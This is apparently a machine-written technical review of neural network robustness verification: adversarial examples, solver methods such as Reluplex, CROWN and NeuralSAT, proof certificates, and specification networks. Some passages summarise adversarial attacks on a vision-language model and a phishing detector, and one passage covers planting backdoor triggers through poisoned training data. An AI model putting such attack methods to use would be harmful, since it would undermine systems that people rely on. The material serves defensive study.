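# Neuro-symbolic tools for finding robustness failures in neural networks: what they can and cannot establish

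## What robustness means and where logic and learning meet

A neural network is a mathematical function with many weights. Training adjusts the weights on examples until the function gives mostly correct answers. A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into categories. It takes a list of numbers (for an image, the brightness values of the pixels), passes them through a series of layers, computes a score for each category and returns the category with the highest score.

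A classifier is robust if its answer stays the same when the input changes in ways that should not matter. High accuracy on test data does not imply robustness. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, dates the modern study of the problem to 2013. That year, two research groups independently found an efficient way to compute small changes to an input that make a network misclassify it. Neuro-symbolic tools look for such failures by combining networks with explicit logic.

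### Local robustness

The usual definition concerns the neighbourhood of a single input. In the form that Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) use in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, it needs a classifier f, a fixed input x*, a distance function d and a number ε ≥ 0. The classifier is locally robust at x* if, for every input x,

d(x*, x) ≤ ε implies f(x) = f(x*).

The perturbation set consists of all inputs within distance ε of x*, and f is robust at x* if it assigns them all the same class. If f classifies x* correctly, any input in the set that f classifies differently is an adversarial example.

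The most common distance, written ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single number in the input. With ε = 4/255, every pixel value in an 8-bit image may change by up to 4 of its 255 steps, about 1.6% of the full range, and all may change at once. Even a small ε allows too many images to test one by one. If each pixel of a 28 × 28 greyscale image may go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, there are 3^784 possible images, roughly 10^374.

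The definition applies to only one input at a time. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) described whole networks by their adversarial accuracy, the share of test inputs for which no change in the perturbation set causes a misclassification. For one classifier of handwritten digits, with each pixel allowed to change by up to a tenth of its range, they found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved robustness for all the others.

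The definition also requires only that the network's label stay the same, not that it be correct, so a network that labels every image "stop sign" counts as robust. Tjeng and colleagues avoid this by requiring the correct label throughout the set. Networks that return quantities instead of classes need another variant. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives one that limits the change in output to a small amount δ.

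A person has to choose d and ε, and the resulting set only approximates the changes that should not matter. The set may contain images that show something else if ε is large, and it leaves out many harmless changes if ε is small.

### The failures that tools look for

Small pixel changes are the best-studied kind of perturbation, and recent models still fail on them. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, attacked Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images in text. For each of 469 pairs of photographs, they altered the first until the model's internal representation of it resembled that of the second, position by position. They counted a success only if the model named the second picture's object, confirmed that it was present and denied that the first picture's object was. The attack succeeded on 38.2% of pairs at ε = 4/255 and on 72% at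 16/255. The researchers had full access to the model and did not require the altered images to survive compression or rescaling. Their figures therefore measure how fragile the model is, not how easily an outsider could exploit it.

Realistic changes include rotation, blur, rain, snow and fog. Rotating an image by a few degrees shifts its edges, which can change many pixels by much more than 4/255, so a proof for a small ε usually does not cover it. *From Snow to Rain* (2026) cites benchmarks on which models trained only on clean images lose more than half their accuracy under natural corruptions. Large pre-trained models can do much better. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), simulated fog lowered accuracy on a standard photograph collection from 68.4% to 66.0% for a classifier without task-specific training, and from 86.6% to 86.1% for one with a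 trained output layer. These figures are averages, so they do not measure how much the worst fog could affect a particular image.

Attackers also use simple changes like these. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. The researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector's image classifier had marked as uncertain. Attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images, without using optimisation.

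Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* covers an inquiry by the US road safety regulator into Tesla's camera-based driving system. In nine incidents, one of which killed a pedestrian, the system did not detect in time that conditions such as glare, fog or dust had impaired its cameras. The fault lay partly in a monitor that should have alerted the driver, so the failure was in the wider system and not only in a classifier.

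Some failures involve a concept, meaning a property that a person can name. In *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) write rules such as "red and octagonal implies stop sign" and search for small input changes that break them. A rule can break without changing the final answer. For example, an attack on the rule "not octagonal implies not stop sign" can produce an image that the network still classifies as a stop sign although the octagon no longer registers in its inner layers. An attack that checks only the predicted class would miss this failure. However, the finding depends on a small added model that reads the concept from those layers, and the error may lie in that model.

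It is less clear what should count as a failure on inputs outside the training data. Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "data manifold" for the inputs that a network will receive in operation, usually a small part of all the inputs it could accept, and they see no reason to require any particular behaviour elsewhere. But in most cases nobody has a precise mathematical definition of the manifold, so specifications approximate it with small regions around the training examples. Xie and colleagues make a related complaint that when a property covers all possible inputs, the violations a solver finds are often unlike any real data and therefore of little value. However, cameras in service do capture scenes that nobody collected for training.

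Finally, an attacker can plant behaviour through poisoned training data. Gu and colleagues (2017), as summarised by Vassilev and colleagues, added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a target class. The trained network then assigned that class to any image with the patch. A robustness check around a clean image can easily miss such a backdoor, because the patch changes a few pixels by a large amount, which puts the patched image outside a small ℓ∞ set. Explicit rules on top of the network do not reliably help. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) reports that the network still learned the trigger in experiments on four reasoning tasks, and that any protection depended on the logic of the task.

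### Three pairings of logic and learning

The most developed way to combine logic and learning is to use logic to check a trained network. The user writes a specification with a condition P on the input and a condition Q on the output, and the tool must decide whether P(x) implies Q(f(x)) for every x. Local robustness has this form, as does a rule from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark that Cordeiro and colleagues use as an example. The ACAS Xu network receives five measurements, such as the distance to an intruding aircraft, and returns one of five advisories. The rule requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

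A common way to verify a property is to search for an input that violates it. The tool translates the network and the negated property into one set of constraints and passes it to a solver. If no input satisfies the constraints, the property holds. If some input does, that input is a counterexample. The annual competition for these tools also uses the negated property in its file format. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules under which a specification defines a counterexample. For robustness, it describes an input within the allowed region for which some other class scores highest.

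In a second pairing, a learned model supplies the part of the specification that nobody can write down in logic, such as what all possible images of stop signs have in common, pixel by pixel. Xie and colleagues train a specification network g to recognise stop signs, then require that if g(x) is "yes", the driving network's output f(x) must be "decelerate". A solver can check this like any other property, but a proof covers the images that g accepts, which may not be exactly the images that show a stop sign.

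The remaining pairing puts the logic inside the model. A network recognises concepts, and explicit rules derive the answer from them. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.9 that a sign is red and 0.8 that it is octagonal. If a rule says that red octagonal signs are stop signs, and the two predictions are independent, the model derives "stop sign" with probability 0.72. A robustness failure in such a model can start when the network misrecognises a concept, which can make the answer wrong even if the rules are correct.

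Some authors reserve the word "neuro-symbolic" for models of this last type. In *Defining neurosymbolic AI*, De Smet and De Raedt (2025) note that people use the term for many kinds of combination, and that one well-known classification lists six. They use what they call the original, stricter sense, a principled integration of neural learning with symbolic knowledge and logical reasoning. DeepProbLog, which attaches network outputs to a probabilistic logic program, is a typical case. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the term much more broadly and includes AlphaGo, the Go-playing program in which networks guide a symbolic search. Xie and colleagues apply the word to their learned specifications. Tools that only check a trained network are usually classed as neural network verification.

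### Verdicts, soundness and completeness

A verifier is a program that tries either to prove that a network meets a specification or to find an input for which it does not. It can return "proved", a counterexample, or "unknown". A timeout counts as "unknown".

A counterexample is easy to check because anyone with the network can run it on the input and look at the result. So when two tools in the competition disagree, Ladner and colleagues place the burden of proof on the one that reports a violation, which must supply an input for the organisers to run through a reference program. A verdict of "proved" normally has no comparably quick test, so its reliability depends on the verifier.

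How far a verifier deserves that trust depends on whether it is sound and complete. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. A verifier can have one of these qualities without the other and still be useless. For example, a program that always answers "unknown" is sound, and one that always answers "proved" is complete.

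Completeness also assumes enough time. Tjeng and colleagues note that under a time limit, a complete verifier behaves like an incomplete one and settles only a fraction of its queries. Incomplete verifiers commonly overestimate what the network can do. *FAME* (2026) explains that this is sound because if the overestimate satisfies a property, the network must satisfy it too. If the overestimate does not satisfy the property, the network still might, so the verifier must return "unknown".

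### A network small enough to check by hand

Many networks use a simple function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero, so that ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Take a network with one input x, two ReLU units and the output

y = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

The network assigns class A if y is positive and class B otherwise. At x = 0 the output is 1.5, so the class is A. Local robustness at x* = 0 with ε = 1 is the claim that y > 0 for every x in [−1, 1].

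Interval arithmetic is the fastest way to bound the output. It tracks the smallest and largest value that each part of the network could take:

- x lies in [−1, 1], so ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1].
- −x also lies in [−1, 1], so ReLU(−x) lies in [0, 1].
- y is therefore at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5 and at most 1.5 − 0 − 0 = 1.5.

The result, [−0.5, 1.5], contains both positive and negative numbers and decides nothing.

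The claim is nevertheless true. Whatever the sign of x, at least one of the two units is zero, so y equals 1.5 − |x| and never drops below 0.5 on this range. The interval bound is correct but too loose, because interval arithmetic treated the units as if they could both reach 1, which would need x to be 1 and −1 at the same time. Tighter bounds, or splitting the problem into x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0, prove the claim. Verifiers that combine bounding with such splits can be complete, as *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) notes.

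For the wider range [−2, 2], interval arithmetic gives [−2.5, 1.5], which again includes both signs. This time the claim is false. At x = 1.6 the units return 1.6 and 0, so y = −0.1, and this single evaluation refutes the claim. "Unknown" was the right result for the bounding method in both cases, even though the claim is true on the narrower range.

### Why a failed search is not a proof

The same network shows how testing can miss a violation. On the range [−1.51, 1.51], the claim fails only where |x| is at least 1.5, which is about 0.7% of the range. A tester who tries a hundred random values will miss the violation about half the time. Practical attacks work much better than random guessing. They follow the gradient, the direction in which the score of the correct class falls fastest. But they can still stop at a point where no small step lowers that score further, even though a counterexample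 exists elsewhere in the set.

Szász and colleagues describe this in verification terms. An attack program that answers "true" whenever it finds no adversarial input is complete, because it always answers "true" when none exist, but it is not sound.

Attacks can miss adversarial examples that exist. Across several networks for digits and small colour photographs, Tjeng and colleagues found more adversarial examples with their exact verifier than with a strong gradient-based attack. Zhang and colleagues also ran an adapted version of an older attack on the same model and image pairs, and by their strict standard it succeeded on none of them at any ε they tried. Anyone who had used only that attack could have concluded that the model was robust. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers repeatedly tested published defences against weak attacks, and others then broke those defences with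 stronger ones. One team circumvented 13 existing defences by designing attacks to fit each of them.

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained 26 networks to give wrong answers at chosen points while resisting attack nearly everywhere else. They discarded every planted counterexample that a stronger attack could still find, which left 206 known counterexamples that standard attacks missed. They then ran verifiers on the networks and found that bugs made three well-established ones, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, report false properties as proved.

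## Proofs and counterexamples from solvers

SoundnessBench showed that a "proved" verdict can be wrong. Most tools reach a verdict through a similar long computation. They turn the network and the negated property into constraints and bound the output over the whole perturbation set. If the bounds are too loose to decide, they split the problem into cases. They stop when they have ruled out every case or found a counterexample.

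### From a network to a formula

Without its activation functions, a network would be a chain of weighted sums, which solvers handle easily. The difficulty comes from functions such as ReLU. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, gave each ReLU unit two variables, one for the value z that enters the function and one for the value a that leaves it. The unit then contributes one constraint, a = ReLU(z), which means

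(z ≥ 0 and a = z) or (z ≤ 0 and a = 0).

The unit is active in the first case and inactive in the second.

Take the small network y = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) again, with the claim that y > 0 for every x in [−1, 1]. The verifier builds this list:

- −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 (the perturbation set)
- z₁ = x and z₂ = −x
- a₁ = ReLU(z₁) and a₂ = ReLU(z₂)
- y = 1.5 − a₁ − a₂
- y ≤ 0 (the negated property)

The last line negates the claim that y > 0 for every x, because a solver looks for a single set of values that meets all the constraints, and the claim is false exactly when some x gives y ≤ 0. For a classifier with many classes, y is the correct class's score minus a rival class's score, and the verifier must rule out y ≤ 0 for each rival.

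SMT solvers, which are general-purpose solvers for logic combined with arithmetic, accept such a list directly. However, a straightforward solver chooses between active and inactive for each unit, so n units give up to 2ⁿ combinations. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, which gives up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

Reluplex delays these choices. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, and starts from values that may violate some constraints. It repairs one violation at a time and splits a unit into two cases only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to determine the state of all the others.

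A mixed-integer solver, the kind Tjeng and colleagues used, represents the same choice as a number d, which is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not. Let l and u be the smallest and largest values that z can take, with l < 0 < u. Four inequalities then determine the output a: a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ ud and a ≤ z − l(1 − d). They force a = z when d = 1 and a = 0 when d = 0.

### Straight lines in place of ReLU

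A verifier can often avoid the choice altogether by enclosing ReLU between straight lines. If l ≥ 0, the unit is always active and a = z. If u ≤ 0, it is always inactive and a = 0. Only a unit with l < 0 < u needs an approximation, and for every z in [l, u]

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU graph, at (l, 0) and (u, u). It is also what the mixed-integer encoding leaves if d may take any value between 0 and 1. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope is free.

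In the small network, the output subtracts both units, so a lower bound on y needs the upper line for each. Both have l = −1 and u = 1, which gives

ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2,

y ≥ 1.5 − (x + 1)/2 − (1 − x)/2 = 0.5.

The terms in x cancel, and the claim is proved. Interval arithmetic reached only −0.5.

The lower line matters when a unit affects the bound in the opposite direction. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, use a network with inputs x₁ in [−1, 1] and x₂ in [−2, 2], two units and one output:

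s = ReLU(−0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1), t = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), y = t − s − 1.

The claim is that y ≤ 0. The upper line gives t ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 3)/3, and s needs a lower line, whose slope α we can choose. With α = 0 the bound is y ≤ 1, and with α = 1 it is y ≤ 1/6, so both choices leave the claim "unknown". With α = 2/3 the terms in x₂ cancel, leaving y ≤ 2(x₁ − 1)/3, which is never above 0, so the claim is proved.

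For deeper networks, the CROWN method works backwards from the output. At each layer it replaces every undecided ReLU with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the unit's weight, until only a linear expression in the inputs remains. This expression is easy to minimize over a box, because at the minimum each input is at one end of its range. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) note in *Beta-CROWN* that any slope α between 0 and 1 for the lower line gives a valid bound. A verifier can therefore improve the slopes by gradient ascent and stop at any time, since a poor choice only loosens the bound.

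### Branch and bound

When no choice of lines decides the question, the verifier splits it into cases. In the small network, one split on the sign of x is enough. When x ≥ 0, y is 1.5 − x, and when x ≤ 0, y is 1.5 + x. Each case is linear, so its lower bound of 0.5 is exact, and the two cases together prove the same result as the relaxation.

α,β-CROWN, which took first place in the 2026 competition, applies this idea to large networks. Its main loop has four steps:

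1. Compute a lower bound on y over the whole perturbation set. If it is positive, the property holds.
2. Otherwise, pick an undecided unit and split the problem into z ≥ 0 and z < 0.
3. Bound y in both cases, and drop any case with a positive bound.
4. Split the remaining cases again, many of them in parallel on a graphics processor.

The loop must end, because a case is linear once every unit in it is decided. If y can still be negative in such a case, any point where it is negative is a counterexample. To choose the next unit to split, the verifier can quickly estimate how much each split would improve the bound, then compute actual bounds for a few of the best candidates.

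Older tools of this kind solved a linear program for every case. Bound propagation is much faster, but by itself it ignores the condition that defines a case. Suppose the condition is x ≥ 0, x lies in [−1, 1], and the verifier has to prove that x + 0.5 is positive. Without the condition, its lower bound is −0.5. Wang and colleagues subtract βx, with β ≥ 0. Since x is not negative within the case, x + 0.5 − βx is never greater than x + 0.5, so a lower bound on the first is also a lower bound on the second. With β = 1 that bound is 0.5, which proves that x + 0.5 is positive in this case. As with α, any permitted value of β gives a valid bound, and the verifier looks for a good one by gradient ascent.

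The multipliers β also let the verifier detect infeasible cases, where a series of splits requires a combination that no input produces, such as x > 0 together with −x > 0. The bound for such a case grows without limit as the multipliers grow, so the verifier can discard it. Wang and colleagues prove that their method with branch and bound is sound and complete, whereas CROWN with branch and bound still needs a linear programming solver to be complete. If the user stops the search early, the lowest bound among the cases still open is a valid bound for the whole set.

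### Clause learning

Plain branch and bound does not record why a case failed, so it may rule out the same combination of units many times. Solvers for purely logical formulas avoid this with conflict-driven clause learning. When a series of guesses leads to a contradiction, the solver works out which guesses caused it and adds a rule, called a clause, that forbids that combination of guesses.

Duong and colleagues built NeuralSAT on this principle. It has one true-or-false variable per unit, for active or inactive, and uses linear programming and bound propagation to test whether a partial assignment is possible. Their run on the network with units s and t takes four steps:

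1. With nothing decided, the bound is y ≤ 1, so y > 0 remains possible. The program guesses that t is inactive.
2. Then y = −s − 1, which is at most −1. This contradicts y > 0, so the program records the clause "t is active" and withdraws its guess.
3. If t is active, x₁ + x₂ > 1. The value entering s is then at least 0.5, so s must be active too, and no guess is needed. The bound is y ≤ 0.5.
4. With both units active, the constraints have no solution, because y = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 3 is at most −0.5. No guess remains to withdraw, so the property holds.

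Clauses are more useful in longer searches. In another of their examples, the program guesses that unit 5 is inactive and, several guesses later, that unit 1 is active. Existing clauses then force units 2, 3 and 4 to be active, but another clause forbids units 3 and 4 from being active together. Tracing the conflict back gives the new clause "unit 1 is inactive or unit 5 is active". The program returns to the point just after its guess about unit 5 and immediately infers that unit 1 is inactive. It skips the guesses in between, which had nothing to do with the conflict.

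NeuralSAT also restarts if a search grows too long, for example after 300 cases. It drops its guesses and tries the units in a new order but keeps the clauses, which hold for the whole problem. Duong and colleagues argue that restarting would do little for plain branch and bound, which has no clauses to carry over.

Correct learned clauses cannot change the verdict, because they follow logically from the original constraints. But clause learning can make a bug more harmful, because if a faulty bound produces a false clause, the verifier may skip a counterexample in a part of the search it has not yet reached.

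### Why the worst case is slow

Katz and colleagues show that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies given linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. The problem is in NP because a proposed input is quick to check. To show that it is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP, they encode 3-SAT, a well-known hard problem, as a network.

A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each made of three variables or their negations, and the task is to find values that make every clause true. If the variables q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 0 or 1, the expression

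1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

equals 1 if at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise, so a single ReLU unit computes a clause. The expression 1 − q handles negation. A final unit adds up the results for all n clauses, and the output constraint requires the sum to equal n. Any input that meets this constraint solves the formula.

Network inputs are real numbers, so the construction also has to exclude values between 0 and 1. The expression printed in the paper allows intermediate values, but this is easy to fix by requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0, which holds within [0, 1] only at x = 0 and x = 1.

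Therefore, no algorithm can settle every such question in polynomial time unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Known complete verifiers can take exponential time. The result does not imply that a typical question is hard. For the ACAS Xu properties that Katz and colleagues tested, the average depth of nested splits never exceeded 69, far below the 300 units in each network. But users cannot rely on this in advance, and a few of the queries in that study still ran out of time.

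### Checking a verdict

Replaying a counterexample is quick, but rounding complicates borderline cases. Until 2026, the competition accepted counterexamples whose inputs violated the input constraints by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this in effect enlarged the perturbation set, so one tool could prove a property while another found a "counterexample" just outside the original set. Under the new rules, the input must meet its constraints exactly. If the output meets its constraints only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still receives its points, but the result does not count as evidence against a tool that reported a proof.

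A valid counterexample shows that the network breaks the specification, but the specification itself may be wrong. One ACAS Xu property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 of the 36 networks tested. A later review judged this behaviour acceptable, because the networks are meant to favour their previous advisory. Another counterexample exposed a real inconsistency between one network and the lookup table that the networks were designed to replace, and the developers planned to retrain that network.

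A proof needs other evidence that it is correct. Komendantskaya (2025) writes in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* that verifying the verifier itself would be close to infeasible, because a mature tool is a large and complex library. Instead, the verifier can output a certificate that a much simpler program can check.

Certificates for linear constraints rest on Farkas' lemma. Write the constraints as Av ≤ b, where v lists the variables. If they have no solution, there are multipliers λ ≥ 0 with λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0. Adding the constraints with these weights cancels every variable and leaves a false statement about numbers. For the small network in the case x ≥ 0, the relevant constraints are

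−x − y ≤ −1.5, x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 0.

The first inequality comes from y = 1.5 − x, and the last is the negated property. With all three weights equal to 1, the inequalities add up to 0 ≤ −0.5, which is impossible. The case x ≤ 0 works the same way. The complete certificate is a tree with one split, two leaves and three weights per leaf.

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added such certificates to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. Their checker compares the root of the tree with the original query, then confirms that each split covers both states of a ReLU in the network. At each leaf, it adds up the constraints and checks for a contradiction. The tree may also contain lemmas, such as a tighter bound on one unit, if each follows from a rule the checker already accepts.

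The researchers tested 180 ACAS Xu queries, of which Marabou proved 113. The certificates had more than 1.46 million leaves, and the check failed on 77 of those leaves. A separate SMT solver, cvc5, confirmed that all 77 cases were impossible, so the certificates were faulty but the verdicts were right. The experiment did not cover every part of Marabou, because the researchers switched off some methods of tightening bounds and Marabou simplified each query before it began to record the proof.

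This first checker was itself a C++ program that used rounded arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) replaces it with one written in Imandra, a system for writing programs and proving theorems about them. The new checker uses exact arithmetic and comes with a proof that it is correct. A bug in Marabou's search can still produce a bad certificate, but the checker should reject it. Cordeiro and colleagues note that exact arithmetic makes checking slower.

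Certificates can also be very large. Marabou's certificates grow with the number of splits, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that this number may be exponential in the number of units. Isac and colleagues explain that if every true property had a short certificate, NP would equal coNP, which would settle a major open problem. Individual proofs may still shrink a good deal. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives a small example whose whole proof is two lemmas at a single node, without any split.

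Solvers can use certificates to learn clauses. If the contradiction at a leaf depends on only some of the splits above it, those splits can never all hold at once. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that the resulting clause is valid. In the example with s and t, the contradiction in step 2 depends only on the guess that t is inactive, so the program could learn "t is active" even if it had first made guesses about twenty other units. *PICID* (2025) learns clauses from Marabou's proofs.

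Other recent papers aim for checkers that do not depend on a single verifier. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) defines certificates made of fractions, which a checker can test in exact arithmetic without relying on the solver. *TorchLean* (2026) applies the approach to bound propagation in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. Many leading tools depend on bound propagation, while Marabou's certificates follow its own simplex-based search. TorchLean's checker recomputes each step and accepts a certificate only if the bounds match. The Lean object being verified also defines how the network runs, so the user need not trust a separate conversion to a verifier's file format.

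### What a proof covers

Even a perfectly checked proof concerns one network, one perturbation set and one property, in exact arithmetic. The ACAS Xu rule against advising "clear of conflict" shows how narrow this can be. In words, it applies whenever the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. The constraints that Katz and colleagues gave to Reluplex require all of the following:

- The distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet.
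- The intruder is within 0.06 radians, about 3.4 degrees, of straight ahead.
- The two aircraft are on almost exactly opposite headings.
- The aircraft's own speed is at least 980 feet per second, and the intruder's is at least 960.

Reluplex reported that the rule holds for the 42 networks tested. That result does not cover an intruder 2,000 feet away or the three networks left out of the test. Retraining a network changes its weights, so the old proof no longer applies.

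A solver's proof of local robustness covers only changes up to a set size around one input. For one input to an ACAS Xu network, Reluplex reported that no change of up to 0.025 in any input value could alter the advisory, but it found an adversarial example within 0.05. For another input, it reported robustness to changes of up to 0.1.

Rounding errors in the verifier, as well as in the network, can invalidate a proof. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues state that their safeguards against rounding errors did not guarantee soundness. Checking a proof certificate in exact arithmetic removes that doubt about the verifier, but the deployed network still rounds its own calculations.

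## Proofs that use a second network as the specification

The input condition of the ACAS Xu rule is a short list of limits, because the network receives distance, angle and speed as numbers. A driving network with a camera receives only pixels, and nobody can write a formula over pixels that picks out exactly the images with a stop sign. Xie and colleagues point out that such a formula would itself be a stop-sign detector, so machine learning would be unnecessary.

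They leave that decision to the specification network g. For a driving network f that returns "left", "right", "accelerate" or "decelerate", the rule is

if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

### The assertion language

Xie and colleagues call their language for such claims NESAL, short for Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language. It borrows its notation from Hoare logic, a standard system for reasoning about programs. Every property has three parts:

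{precondition} network calls {postcondition}

The precondition restricts the inputs. The network calls compute an output for each input, and the same network may appear several times. The postcondition states what must then be true of the inputs and outputs. Both conditions can combine comparisons with "and", "or" and "not", but they cannot contain "for every" or "there exists". The stop-sign rule looks like this:

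{x₁ = x₂} y₁ ← f(x₁), y₂ ← g(x₂) {if y₂ = "yes", then y₁ = "decelerate"}

The precondition ensures that both networks receive the same image.

This form of specification can also express older kinds of property. For local robustness, the precondition is d(x*, x) ≤ ε and the property requires f(x*) = f(x). For fairness, the property requires f to give equal outputs for two people who differ only in a sensitive feature such as sex, so a counterexample is a pair of inputs.

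### Two networks in one set of constraints

To check a NESAL property, the verifier writes constraints for every unit of f, as for any other query, and does the same for g. It then adds the precondition and the negated postcondition, which here means that g returns "yes" and f does not return "decelerate". The network f has the property exactly when no input satisfies the whole list. (Theorem 1 in the extended version of the paper has "satisfiable" where it needs "unsatisfiable", although the remark beside it gives the correct condition.)

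The solver handles constraints from all networks the same way, so Xie and colleagues needed few changes to Marabou. Their version, NSV, reads several networks, tracks which variable belongs to which network, and returns counterexamples that involve more than one network. However, both networks must use functions that the solver supports, and each unit in g makes the problem larger. A big, accurate detector can therefore make a query too slow even if f is small.

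### Keeping unrealistic images out

A specification network can also limit the claim to realistic inputs. For this purpose Xie and colleagues use an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. It usually does this well for images like its training data and badly for others, so a large difference between input and output suggests an unfamiliar image. If P is the original requirement on f, the new property is

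{true} y₁ ← f(x), y₂ ← g(x) {if d(x, y₂) ≤ ε, then P(x, y₁)}

Any counterexample must now break P and also be an image that the autoencoder reproduces to within ε.

How well this works depends on the autoencoder. One that copied every input perfectly would exclude nothing, not even random noise. A very selective one could exclude real but unusual scenes, such as a sign half covered in snow, so the proof would not cover them.

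### The experiment

Xie and colleagues tested three properties on handwritten digits and on ten classes of German traffic signs:

| Property | Role of g | Result on digits | Result on traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1: if g detects class c, f returns c | Detector for one class | Counterexamples, one timeout | Always proved |
| P2: if the image is familiar and f returns c, f's confidence exceeds δ | Autoencoder | Always a counterexample | Always a counterexample |
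| P3: the outputs of f and g differ by at most ε | Second classifier | Always a counterexample | Always a counterexample |

Each dataset had 10 tasks for P1 (one per class), 200 for P2 (with different values of ε and δ), and 10 for P3 (with different values of ε). Five repetitions with newly trained networks brought the total to 2,200 tasks, each with a 30-minute limit.

The networks were tiny, with 10 to 105 hidden units each. To keep the problems manageable, the researchers shrank the traffic signs to 16 × 16 pixels and, for P2, the digits to 14 × 14.

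The many counterexamples are unsurprising, because nobody had trained the networks to satisfy these properties. P1 and P3 have "true" as their precondition, so they cover every possible input, including meaningless ones, and two separately trained networks are likely to disagree somewhere in so large a space. The results show that an existing solver can handle such queries at this scale.

P2's formula also differs from its description. Xie and colleagues describe P2 as requiring f to classify familiar images correctly and with high confidence, but the formula requires only that f be confident whenever it returns class c. The formula contains no correct label, so a network that confidently classified every familiar image as a "3" could satisfy it.

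To compare counterexamples with and without the autoencoder, the researchers also removed the condition about familiar images from P2 and ran the original Marabou on the digit networks. The counterexamples were often random noise, and none looked close to a real digit. The researchers show two counterexamples found with the autoencoder, which they judged much more meaningful. This supports the idea that an autoencoder makes counterexamples more useful for debugging, but the evidence is a visual comparison of selected images. The researchers did not measure how realistic the whole set was.

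### Proofs that hold because g never returns "yes"

All the proofs in the experiment came from P1 on traffic signs, with ten classes and five repetitions. In the extended version of the paper, Xie and colleagues suggest that the networks satisfied the property because the images had low resolution. In the conference version, they instead write that the property was probably "vacuously true", because g did not detect the class it was meant to detect.

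An "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. If g never returns "yes", the solver cannot find an image on which g returns "yes" and f is wrong, so it reports a proof for any f. The proof is sound but contains no information about f. For example, a driving network that accelerated at every stop sign would pass.

A user can check for the extreme case by leaving f out and using the solver to search for any input that makes g return "yes". If none exists, the proof is vacuous. If one does, it may still be noise, so the user should also count how many of the class's labelled images g recognises. Neither version of the paper gives accuracy figures for the specification networks.

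### What a proof implies about missed signs

Suppose instead that g recognises most stop signs and the solver proves the rule. The network f then decelerates at every image for which g returns "yes", so it can miss a real sign only if g misses it too. If m_f and m_g are the shares of real signs that the two networks miss,

m_f ≤ m_g.

A solver cannot compute m_g, because that would require the definition of a stop sign that nobody can write, so m_g has to be estimated from labelled images. Suppose g misses 20 out of 1,000 randomly chosen images of stop signs. Its estimated miss rate is 2%, and with 95% confidence the true rate is below about 2.9%. The proof extends that limit to f. To bring the limit down to 0.01%, g would have to recognise the sign in about 30,000 images without a miss.

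These figures apply only to conditions like those in the sample. If all the photographs show signs in daylight, g may miss far more signs at night, so the 2.9% limit does not apply there, although the inequality still holds.

A tester could also run f directly on the same 1,000 images. Given the proof, all of f's misses must be among g's 20. If f misses 12, its own 95% limit is about 1.9%, which is lower than the limit derived from g. So if the labelled images are available, the proof does not improve the estimate of f's miss rate. The proof is more useful when the developer of f has no access to the images. For example, a regulator could test g once on a large private collection, and the developer could then prove the rule for each new version of f.

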